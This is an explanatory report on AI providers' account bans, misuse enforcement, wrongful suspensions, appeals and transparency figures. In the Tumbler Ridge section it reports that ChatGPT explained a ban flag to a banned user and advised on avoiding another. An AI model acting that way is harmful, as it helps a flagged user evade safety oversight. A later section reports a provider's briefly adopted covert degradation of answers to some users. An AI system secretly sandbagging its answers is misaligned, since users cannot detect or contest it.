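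OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a typical success. Earlier that year, WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about a network of scammers, probably in the Cambodian border town of Poipet. They used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, translate messages to their targets and forge passports and legal notices. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. The scammers' chats suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, although OpenAI could not verify the losses. Some chats mentioned detention and escape attempts, so a few of the banned users may have been trafficking victims.

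Bans can also come late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacker used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The operation lasted a month and relied entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. They then built a site for searching by name for people connected with a political movement.

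Stolen keys make violations harder to detect and can make bans unfair. The hacker's software rotated among the keys to blend the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic warns that activity on a stolen key appears to come from its rightful owner. Banning the account stops the attack but also punishes a victim of the crime. The company could also stop the attack by disabling the key and calling the customer.

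Anthropic was more successful against a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The agency had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had seen them before Anthropic removed the account. But a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic got its material on the radio every day, and Anthropic found the account only after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary force.

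It is hard to tell from these cases how quickly the companies act. OpenAI does not date the WhatsApp lead or the bans that followed, and Anthropic does not date the Wagner tip or the removal. The three weeks and the month are how long the misuse lasted, including any time before Anthropic noticed it. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic cautions that its examples are not typical misuse. The reports are good evidence that providers can find serious offenders and cut them off, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the bans prevented, because they rarely cover what the offenders did afterwards.

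### Users who come back

Some offenders return after a ban. In October 2025, OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia and also appeared to use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so a ban by one provider may remove only some of the models they use. Anthropic has seen influence operators hide by using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and using services that mask their location.

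The most serious known case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account that contained discussions of gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

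On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's existing system for identifying banned users who return had failed to detect this person.

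In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals, which no longer required a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria. She also promised better detection of repeat offenders, periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems and a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

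OpenAI has not explained how it missed the user's second account. In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed the journalist Mark Follman, who had read large parts of the user's chat history. OpenAI had declined to tell Follman whether its systems ever flagged the account. He reported that when the user told ChatGPT about the earlier ban, the chatbot explained the flag and gave advice on avoiding another. If so, OpenAI's secrecy about its detection methods was of limited use, because ChatGPT was helping a banned user avoid detection. By early September, the company faced 37 lawsuits over the shooting, including the 30 reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

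No one can know whether a call to the police in 2025 would have prevented the attack. The ban did not keep the user away from ChatGPT. After a case like this, a company will want to flag more conversations and link more accounts, and both will catch more innocent people.

### Why rare violations lead to wrongful bans

The proportion of bans that hit innocent people depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose that a provider has 100 million accounts, that its software catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users, and that it bans everyone it flags. (This is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any company.)

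| | 1% of accounts violate | 0.1% violate | 0.001% violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators banned | 900,000 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Innocent users banned | 99,000 | 99,900 | 99,999 |
| Share of bans that are wrong | About 10% | About 53% | About 99% |

The software is equally accurate in all three columns. Only the base rate, the share of accounts that violate the rules, changes. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of violators caught and *f* the share of innocent users flagged, the share of bans that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. When *p* is tiny, a provider could truthfully say that its software misjudges only one innocent user in a thousand even though most of the people it bans have done nothing wrong.

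Human review can greatly reduce wrongful bans. Suppose that in the middle column, reviewers clear nine in ten of the innocent users and mistakenly clear one in twenty of the violators. Wrongful bans fall from 99,900 to 9,990, or about 10 per cent of all bans. However, 4,500 violators keep their accounts, and staff have to review 189,900 cases, which would take nearly 16,000 hours at five minutes each. These figures also hold only if reviewers don't simply repeat the software's mistakes, which they may well do if they see only a high score and the flagged passage.

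The right amount of automation therefore depends on the offence. A provider can reasonably suspend an account automatically after a match with a known child-abuse image, because false matches are so rare. No hash can identify someone who is planning a massacre. Software can help decide which users' conversations a person should read, but people planning massacres are so rare that most of the users it flagged would be innocent, such as novelists, worried parents and people discussing the news, and banning everyone flagged would ban them too.

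### Two wrongful suspensions

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended all of the more than 60 accounts in the Claude organisation of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had found "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings". Anthropic did not identify the rule. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories, their saved skills and Claude's connections to their other software. Pato Molina, the firm's chief technology officer, complained in a widely shared post on X.

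Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) could not establish whether Anthropic had found the mistake itself or reacted to the publicity. The only explanation anyone has given is that the suspension was a false positive. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) attributes that explanation to Anthropic, while NDTV quotes Molina as writing that it was "apparently" a false positive. Neither outlet reports which signals caused the error.

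In its database of AI incidents, the OECD, an international economic organisation, treats the suspension as a malfunction of automated enforcement (OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026)). This omits the human review described in the notice. Either somebody at Anthropic looked at the evidence against an innocent company and confirmed it, or Anthropic told a customer about a review that never took place. The letter that a user in Georgia published in the autumn contained very similar wording, so the sentence about human review may be part of a template.

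OpenAI's error in June 2026 affected many unrelated users at once. OpenAI wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru, a monitoring service, kept a copy of the updates in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI announced at 13:26 UTC on 5 June that it was investigating, had identified the problem by 14:20 and disclosed the wrongful suspensions at 15:19. The fault affected logins and Codex, the company's coding tool.

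OpenAI marked the incident as resolved at 16:09, but it was still repairing subscriptions and credits that evening, and at 21:19 it reported finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the first update. Some suspensions may have started before that update. The status log doesn't include the number of accounts affected or the cause of the fault.

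A fault that affects many people at once is relatively easy to notice, and a company can reverse it in bulk. Google did this for its coding tool, Antigravity. After vrbarros asked for help with a suspension in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a reply on Google's developer forum announced a "system-wide automated unban" for all affected accounts. An isolated mistake can take much longer to fix. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they had taken software apart to see how it worked, which is known as reverse engineering. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologized, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

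## Notice, reasons and internal appeals

A wrongly banned user usually has to persuade the company that it made a mistake. How well they can do that depends on the ban notice and the company's appeal form.

### What a banned user receives

OpenAI's ban emails can be very short. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user posted one from December 2025 saying that OpenAI had "identified activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and was ending access immediately. The email gave the account's identification number but did not identify a rule, date or conversation, or provide a way to object. A subscriber who lost access in July 2026 described a similar email in *Account Deactivated* (2026). OpenAI does sometimes name a category, as when it banned the security researcher for "Cyber Abuse".

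Some users get no email. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified reports of closures on 7 November. Most of these users said they learned of the closure from a message on the login screen that their account no longer existed or was inactive. OpenAI evidently expects this, since its help page has instructions for people who have lost access without receiving an email.

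Google makes firmer promises. Google's *Your account is disabled* says that users will get an explanation when they try to sign in, and that in some cases Google also sends an email or text message. Google Cloud, which rents computing services to businesses, says that it notifies customers affected by abuse, without the "may" that OpenAI uses. Notice can still come after a service has stopped working. A developer who used Google's Gemini models to make audio descriptions for blind people wrote in *Google Cloud account globally restricted after legitimate Gemini API use* (2026) that their projects stopped about 20 minutes before the notice arrived.

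Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets out a sensible series of steps for Gemini API customers. Google may email a customer to understand their use, limit their access, suspend them temporarily or, as a last resort, close the account. But the policy says only that Google "may" take each step, so it does not promise to contact customers before suspending them. Users in some countries have a statutory right to reasons, however a company words its policy.

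### The routes of appeal

All three companies let users appeal, but they publish different amounts of detail about what follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to appeal | A form, after logging in to the banned account | A link in the ban email, or a web form | A "Start Appeal" button after signing in |
| Reviewer | The Safeguards team | "Our team" | A Google reviewer, at least for second appeals |
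| Time target | None on its appeals page | 10 business days, on a page about UK law | None on its appeals page |
| Second appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed, but no third for some violations |
| Saved data | Export, restricted for some violations | No stated right of export after a ban | Download from some services, with exceptions |
| Refund | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

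Anthropic sends appeals to its Safeguards team, so the team that enforces the usage policy also appears to review its own bans. The company currently warns that replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch.

OpenAI writes that it "will" reverse a ban if the appeal succeeds, but only that it "may reassess" a decision in light of any new information from the user. Users therefore have no firm promise that anyone will reconsider their case.

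OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets the 10-day target and allows longer for complex cases. OpenAI will follow up only if it needs more information or has something further to share, so a user who has heard nothing for three weeks may not know whether their case is still pending or has already been decided against them.

Users can also contest a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change one's behaviour, and the company accepts appeals through the same link or form as for a ban. Anthropic handles objections to warnings by email. Contesting a warning can be worthwhile even though the user still has access, because both companies count earlier violations against a user.

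When Anthropic pauses an organisation, members whose own accounts are in good standing see it listed as on hold after they log in, with a button marked "Request a review". This should prevent some of the confusion seen at the agricultural technology firm, whose staff had to work out for themselves that the company was the target. The notice doesn't identify which colleague or conversation led to the pause.

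Losing saved work can matter more than losing the service. The July subscriber had built more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and 15 agents for their business. Google normally lets people download some of their data, but it may refuse after a hijacking, a legal request or the most serious content violations. Refusing after a hijacking makes sense because the person asking for the data may be the hijacker, but it also keeps the victim from getting their data. In *My account has been deactivated*, an OpenAI customer also reported losing access to a prepaid balance of about 400 dollars.

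### How appeals go in practice

After OpenAI closed a wave of accounts in November 2026, users complained that their appeals failed almost immediately. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) describes a user of about four years whose first appeal reportedly failed this way. The user then sent a fuller appeal, and OpenAI rejected it about a minute later, which the user said was "too fast for anyone to have read it". After that, support replied to every message instantly, referring the user back to the closed appeal.

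These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI had not explained the closures when VPNLab collected them. A quick rejection can be correct. For example, the company may need very little time to confirm that an image matches a known child-abuse image. But nobody can read a detailed explanation and compare it with months of conversations in a minute. If the user's timings are right, either software decided the second appeal or a person rejected it after barely looking at it.

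The July subscriber's case suggests a different failure. They appealed on the day of the ban and received a reply admitting an error and promising to restore the account. Two days after the ban, with the account still closed, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision to issue "a warning" and would consider no more appeals. If the subscriber's description is accurate, the person or system that sent the second reply either had not seen the first or had misread the penalty.

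In the same discussion, a user with a ban email dated 5 June described an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts that day, but it is unclear from the post whether this was one of them. According to *Account Deactivated*, support staff then suggested a "reappeal" but could not estimate how long it would take. OpenAI told the July subscriber, by contrast, that no more appeals were possible.

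Winning an appeal may not fully restore an account. VPNLab reports that one Pro subscriber lost an account in an earlier wave at the end of June and got it back a week later with an apology, but on the free plan.

Google's customers mostly complain about delay. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, expected to regain access within 24 to 72 hours of appealing and was still waiting after 90 hours. Businesses on Google Cloud can wait much longer. In *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project* (Khaled_m, 2025), a customer asked why an appeal had gone unanswered for more than eight days. A Google community manager replied that the official guidance suggested two business days, but that appeals over major violations did not follow it in practice. In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026),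 the same manager later told customers that they might wait up to three weeks and warned them not to send a second appeal for the same case, because a duplicate could send them to the back of the queue.

Three weeks offline could ruin a small software firm. A provider can more easily defend taking that long to review a difficult case than keeping the customer's product offline during the review, particularly if the cutoff was caused by a stolen key that the customer has already replaced.

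### Why an appeal depends on reasons

An appeal is useful mainly because the user knows things the company does not. A chemistry student can explain that the flagged question came from a textbook, and a novelist can send the chapter that contains the murder. They can do this only if they know which conversation caused the ban. Otherwise, they can only vouch for their own character. The July subscriber's appeal to the forum mostly did this, describing three years of loyalty to ChatGPT and several friends who had switched from Claude. None of this helps a reviewer decide whether a particular conversation broke a rule.

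ErikaB told Google Cloud customers that their appeal must explain what caused the problem, how they fixed it and whether the conduct was intentional. In *Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking*, a customer wrote that Google had suspended their project because of apparent hijacking. To explain the cause, they needed to find the stolen key, but the suspension blocked the logs and security dashboard that could identify it. They searched the application's own settings and found no leak. More than a week after appealing, they had heard nothing.

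The form can also prevent a proper answer. In *Requesting Help*, a user who had written a detailed analysis of what went wrong found that Google's form accepted only 500 characters, or about 80 words. Another user, in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, found only a checkbox.

A ban notice that names a category of violation is more useful than one that gives no reason. The security researcher banned in October 2026 for "Cyber Abuse" could infer that the ban concerned their technical work, not their payment card or location. By the researcher's account, the dispute was about what OpenAI's rules covered, and a user can hardly argue about that without knowing which rule the company applied.

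Sometimes telling users the ground for a ban doesn't give them enough information to contest it. VPNLab describes a Pro subscriber whom OpenAI banned in November for an alleged link to a previously banned account. The user replied that they had no other account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. It is very hard to prove that one has no second account. If OpenAI had partly identified the other account, or said whether the link was a shared card or a shared device, the user might have realised that the account belonged to a relative or a former employee.

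Writing down reasons may also prevent mistakes before any appeal. A reviewer who has to state the rule and the conduct must check that the rule covers the conduct. That check is easier to skip when the reviewer only has to click to confirm a high score. It is unknown how much written reasons improve decisions about AI accounts, but they add little work when a person already reviews the case.

### What studies of online moderation found

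The best evidence on how people respond to explanations comes from social media, although the penalty there is usually a removed post rather than a lost account. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, a network of discussion groups run largely by volunteers, and compared users' behaviour after removals with and without explanations. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for a company that has to write millions of them.

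Moderators chose when to explain their decisions, so this was not an experiment. They may have made more effort with people who seemed likely to improve. The study's statistical controls cannot rule that out entirely.

Jhaver and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation or had read the group's rules beforehand were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again, though people who read rules may simply be more cooperative.

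*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on a closely related question. In a Reddit group with over 13 million subscribers, software displayed the rules at the top of some discussions but not others. The notices raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and increased their participation by 70 per cent on average. Because the assignment was random, the notices almost certainly caused these increases. The result supports telling people the rules before they break them, but is weaker evidence about explaining a penalty afterwards.

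*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people faced an unfavourable moderation decision and had different ways to appeal, or none. Compared with having no appeal, no form of appeal improved their view of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feeling of control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision, the use of automation, inconsistent enforcement and the idea of moderating content at all.

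A provider therefore should not expect an appeal form to make its bans seem legitimate. But the experiment measured people's perceptions, and an appeal can still be worth having because it corrects mistakes. The appeals that OpenAI's users describe would neither correct mistakes nor make people feel better about the system.

These studies mostly concern people who want to stay in a community and will change their behavior if they know how. Many banned chatbot users are probably similar, but a fraud ring may instead use an explanation to avoid the next ban.

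### The case for withholding reasons

Companies have two good arguments for not explaining a ban. An explanation can reveal the signals they use to detect misuse, and it can alert someone under investigation. If OpenAI told a user that it had banned them for planning an attack and had given their conversations to the police, the user could destroy evidence, warn accomplices or act sooner.

Banking law restricts explanations that could tip off a customer under suspicion. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government may not tell anyone involved about the report. In the UK, a bank employee who tips off a customer in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison for up to two years. The customer may notice only a late payment, and any explanation the bank gives must not reveal the report.

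The comparison supports silence in far too few cases to justify AI providers' usual notices. The US rule keeps secret only the existence of a report to the authorities, and most bans for spam, resale or an unsupported location involve no such report. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the US child-abuse clearing house about one report for every 750 accounts it banned. The company also refers other kinds of cases to the authorities, but these would have to be far more common to justify silence as a general practice.

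Banning a user can tip them off to an investigation. A bank can avoid this by reporting a customer and leaving the account open, but someone who suddenly loses access to ChatGPT after asking about explosives will probably guess why, whatever the notification email contains. If investigators need secrecy, they may want the provider to delay the ban and watch the account, which carries its own risks. Once the user is banned, a vague explanation protects the investigation less than it would at a bank, and it leaves an innocent user just as confused.

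Explaining why access was cut off can also expose a provider's detection methods, and that risk continues after an investigation ends. Telling someone that their card was reported stolen reveals almost nothing about those methods, but describing the traffic pattern that exposed a network of false accounts could help its owners rebuild it.

### Ways to give partial reasons

A provider can name the rule and the conduct behind a closure without revealing the signal it used to detect that conduct. It might write, "We closed your account under our rule against resale, because of requests made through your API key between 3 and 9 October." An innocent firm could check its records for that week and perhaps find a stolen key, while a reseller would learn little it did not already know.

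Where an investigation really requires secrecy, the provider can delay giving its reasons. Delayed-notice search warrants in US law offer a model. A judge can let investigators search a property and inform the occupant later, normally within 30 days, and the investigators must show good cause for any extension. A provider could similarly set a date for explaining a ban and require a senior employee outside the investigation to approve any further delay. Without a fixed date, a delay can easily become permanent because nobody has a reason to end it. Even 30 days would be far too long for an innocent firm whose product has stopped working, so the provider would need to offer such customers a faster review.

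If some evidence is too sensitive to show the user at all, the provider can give the full file to a reviewer who had no part in the ban and whose job is to look for mistakes. British courts do something similar in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the person who cannot see it. After seeing the evidence, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person.

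That restriction weakens the method, because the reviewer can notice that a signal is unreliable but may not know, for example, that the user was teaching a toxicology class that week. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the allegations for them to give their special advocates effective instructions. A provider that adopts this method for banned users should likewise tell them the substance of the accusation, even when it has to keep the evidence secret.

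Of these methods, naming the rule and the conduct is the best default because it gives the user something specific to respond to and places little burden on the provider. Delay and private review suit the rare cases where a named employee can record a specific danger in telling the user more.

### Restrictions that the user cannot see

All of these arrangements depend on the user knowing that something has happened. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models would sometimes give users weaker answers without notice.

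Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which covered requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors" and adding a small amount of training to alter its behaviour. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

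Anthropic made only the restriction on AI development invisible. When a request triggered the safeguards for hacking, biology or distillation, Fable visibly passed it to a less capable model.

Researchers objected to the covert limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

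Some critics accepted the restriction and objected mainly to its concealment. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, to stop others from developing frontier models with Fable, but he called hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, similarly found the visible filters for hacking and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

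Their distinction is a good one because a banned user knows to appeal or buy another service, while someone who receives a deliberately poor answer can't contest a restriction they don't know about. They may spend days testing the answer, pay for computing time to run it, and blame their own work when it fails. Even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable or a lesser model was answering them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

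Anthropic did publish the policy, and the critics learned of it from the system card rather than by catching Fable giving a bad answer. But a general warning that some answers may be worse does not help users identify which ones to distrust, and if anything gives everyone who works on AI a reason to doubt them all.

Anthropic reversed the policy by 10 June, the day after the release. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

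The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes how Anthropic now handles flagged requests. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model has answered. On the standard API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a machine-readable reason from a fixed set of categories. Developers can then try again, send the request to another model themselves or choose to have Anthropic do so automatically. Within seconds of the decision, they can see which rule was applied, but not the signal that led to the block. Anthropic could use the same approach in its ban emails.

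Anthropic told Goldman that making the safeguards visible might mean more false positives while it refined them. The hidden version may well have affected fewer innocent researchers, although only Anthropic could have measured that, because none of them would have known to complain. But a false positive does less harm when the user can see it. A researcher whose harmless question goes to Opus 4.8 gets a somewhat weaker answer, knows why, and can rephrase the question or take it to another company.

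## Transparency reports and what the ban figures show

Users' stories show how a wrongful ban happens, but outsiders depend on transparency reports to judge how common such bans are. In these reports, a company periodically publishes figures about its own enforcement. Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals, and the number of bans jumped in 2026.

### Two years of Anthropic's figures

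Anthropic (2025) released its first totals, covering the second half of 2024, in February 2025 and has updated them every six months since. The last three columns below are calculated from its rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
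| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the six months before. More than three quarters of the bans in the table date from that half-year. Anthropic (2026) gave no reason for the rise when it published the figures in July, and did not break them down by rule, country or type of account.

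Anthropic may have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025, it described bans only as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. If the totals then began to include bans for resale and hidden locations, the earlier periods are a poor baseline. But the wider wording already applied to the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts, so it does not explain the jump that followed. User growth probably contributed, though it would have to have been extraordinary to cause an eightfold rise alone.

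Another possible explanation is that Anthropic caught a large number of accounts that software had created in bulk, but there were more appeals than this would suggest. Few people would bother to appeal for a throwaway account, so the appeal rate should have collapsed. If the ten million extra bans had produced no appeals, and other users had appealed as often as before, Anthropic would have received about 50,000 appeals, but it received 398,000. Either many of the extra bans hit people who wanted their accounts back, or fraudsters also appealed in large numbers, which software would make easy.

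The share of appeals that succeeded also more than tripled. At the late-2025 rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, but Anthropic made 29,000 more than that. Its bans may have become less accurate. Its reviewers may also have become more careful or more lenient, which would be good for users. Or a single fault may have wrongly banned tens of thousands of people at once. OpenAI had faulty suspensions in June, though their scale is unknown. Anthropic could show which of these happened by publishing reversals by month and by rule.

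### What can be inferred from reversals

Anthropic's figures for bans, appeals and reversals can produce estimates of wrongful bans that differ by a factor of almost 30. If the 10.6 per cent success rate of appeals applied to all 11.4 million bans, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. A defender of the company could instead count only the 42,000 reversals as errors, which gives an error rate of 0.37 per cent.

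Neither figure is an error rate. If *w* is the share of bans that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* is the share of their appeals that succeed, then reversals make up *w* × *a* × *r* of all bans, assuming Anthropic never reverses a correct ban. Anthropic's figures put that product at 0.37 per cent, but the estimate of *w* depends almost entirely on *a* and *r*, which outsiders do not know.

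| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of those appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| Half | Half | 168,000 | 1.5% |
| One in ten | Half | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5%, the average for all banned users | All | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

As the bottom row shows, the figure of 1.2 million assumes that innocent users appeal no more often than fraudsters and that Anthropic recognises every one of its mistakes. The first assumption is probably false, because a subscriber who has lost months of work has far more reason to appeal than someone with a hundred spare accounts. But many innocent people will not appeal, because they never see the email, don't know what they would be answering, or have a free account and can simply move to another chatbot.

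The top row isn't a firm minimum, because a company can reverse a ban that was correct at the time. For example, it might give a student a second chance or restore a firm that has replaced a stolen key. But Anthropic labels the figure "Appeal Overturns", which suggests that it excludes accounts restored without an appeal. It is unclear whether the total includes any of the accounts that Belo, the Argentine firm, got back in April.

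A rejected appeal is poor evidence that the ban was right, because the company is judging its own work. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an OpenAI user posted a reply from the company's support staff, who sympathised with people whose appeals OpenAI had reviewed "before a broader fix was in place". If the reply is genuine, OpenAI may have rejected appeals because its reviewers relied on the same faulty system that had produced the bans.

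Anthropic also does not specify whether a ban on a company with 70 staff counts as one ban or 70, or whether two appeals from one user count separately. It is unclear whether the 398,000 appeals include those still pending at the end of June. If they do, the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6 per cent.

Even with perfect definitions, the reversal rate would be a bad target. A company could lower it by rejecting more appeals or making the appeal form harder to find, which would improve the published figure but leave users worse off.

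### A random audit of bans

Checking bans whether or not anyone appealed is a much better way to find the error rate. The provider would draw 1,000 bans at random from the half-year's total and give them to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. To keep the review blind, it would remove the software's score and the outcome, and mix in accounts that the software had flagged but that were not banned. Without those accounts, reviewers would know that a colleague had already found every user guilty. Two people would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

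If the reviewers found that 50 of the 1,000 bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent. The margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, using the usual formula for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The true rate would then probably lie between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. For Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, that is about 415,000 to 725,000 wrongful bans, a far narrower range than the range based on appeal figures. The margin hardly depends on the total number of bans, so a provider with 100,000 bans would need almost as large a sample for the same precision.

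A sample of 1,000 bans is too small to measure rare errors precisely. If 0.4 per cent of bans were wrong, reviewers could expect to find about four, but might find one or eight by chance. Splitting the sample equally among four grounds for banning would leave 250 cases for each and widen the margin of error around a 5 per cent error rate to 2.7 percentage points. A sensible provider would therefore check more of the bans where mistakes do the most damage, such as those on business customers, and then weight the results by each group's share of all bans.

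Reviewers make mistakes too, and these distort the estimated error rate most when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of bans are wrong, and reviewers spot all of them but also judge 2 per cent of the correct bans to be wrong. They would report an error rate of about 3 per cent, three times the real one. The provider can measure how often reviewers make mistakes by including cases with known answers, such as accounts whose owners have admitted to fraud, and then adjust the estimate.

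A harder problem is that reviewers see only what is in the file, which may not show that someone stole the user's API key or that the user was taking a toxicology class. The provider could write to some of the sampled users and ask them to explain the conduct in question. Comparing those cases with the rest of the sample would show how many mistakes reviewers miss when they don't hear from the user, and give some idea of how much a proper hearing would help.

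The audit would take little work compared with the appeals that Anthropic already handles. Reviewing 1,000 cases twice, at half an hour per review, would take 1,000 hours, while handling 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours even at five minutes each. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because staff would read the conversations of people who had not asked for a review. A provider could limit this by showing reviewers only the flagged material and its immediate context.

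OpenAI wrote in its EU transparency report for 2024 that human raters periodically checked the output of its automated systems for accuracy, but it gave no error rate for bans. Its only accuracy figure was a 42 per cent improvement in a new version of its moderation model, on a measure that combines false alarms with missed violations. This does not show how accurate the old version was, and OpenAI gave the figure in connection with custom versions of ChatGPT, not account closures.

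### What OpenAI publishes worldwide

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for bans or appeals, although it gives precise figures on other subjects. In the first half of 2026, the company received 620 government requests for user data other than the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It sent 126,597 reports to the US child-abuse clearing house, more than eight times as many as Anthropic.

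Figures on government requests and child-abuse reports mostly cover what OpenAI passes on to the authorities, so they do not show how the company treats its own users. OpenAI may still have legal reasons to track them closely.

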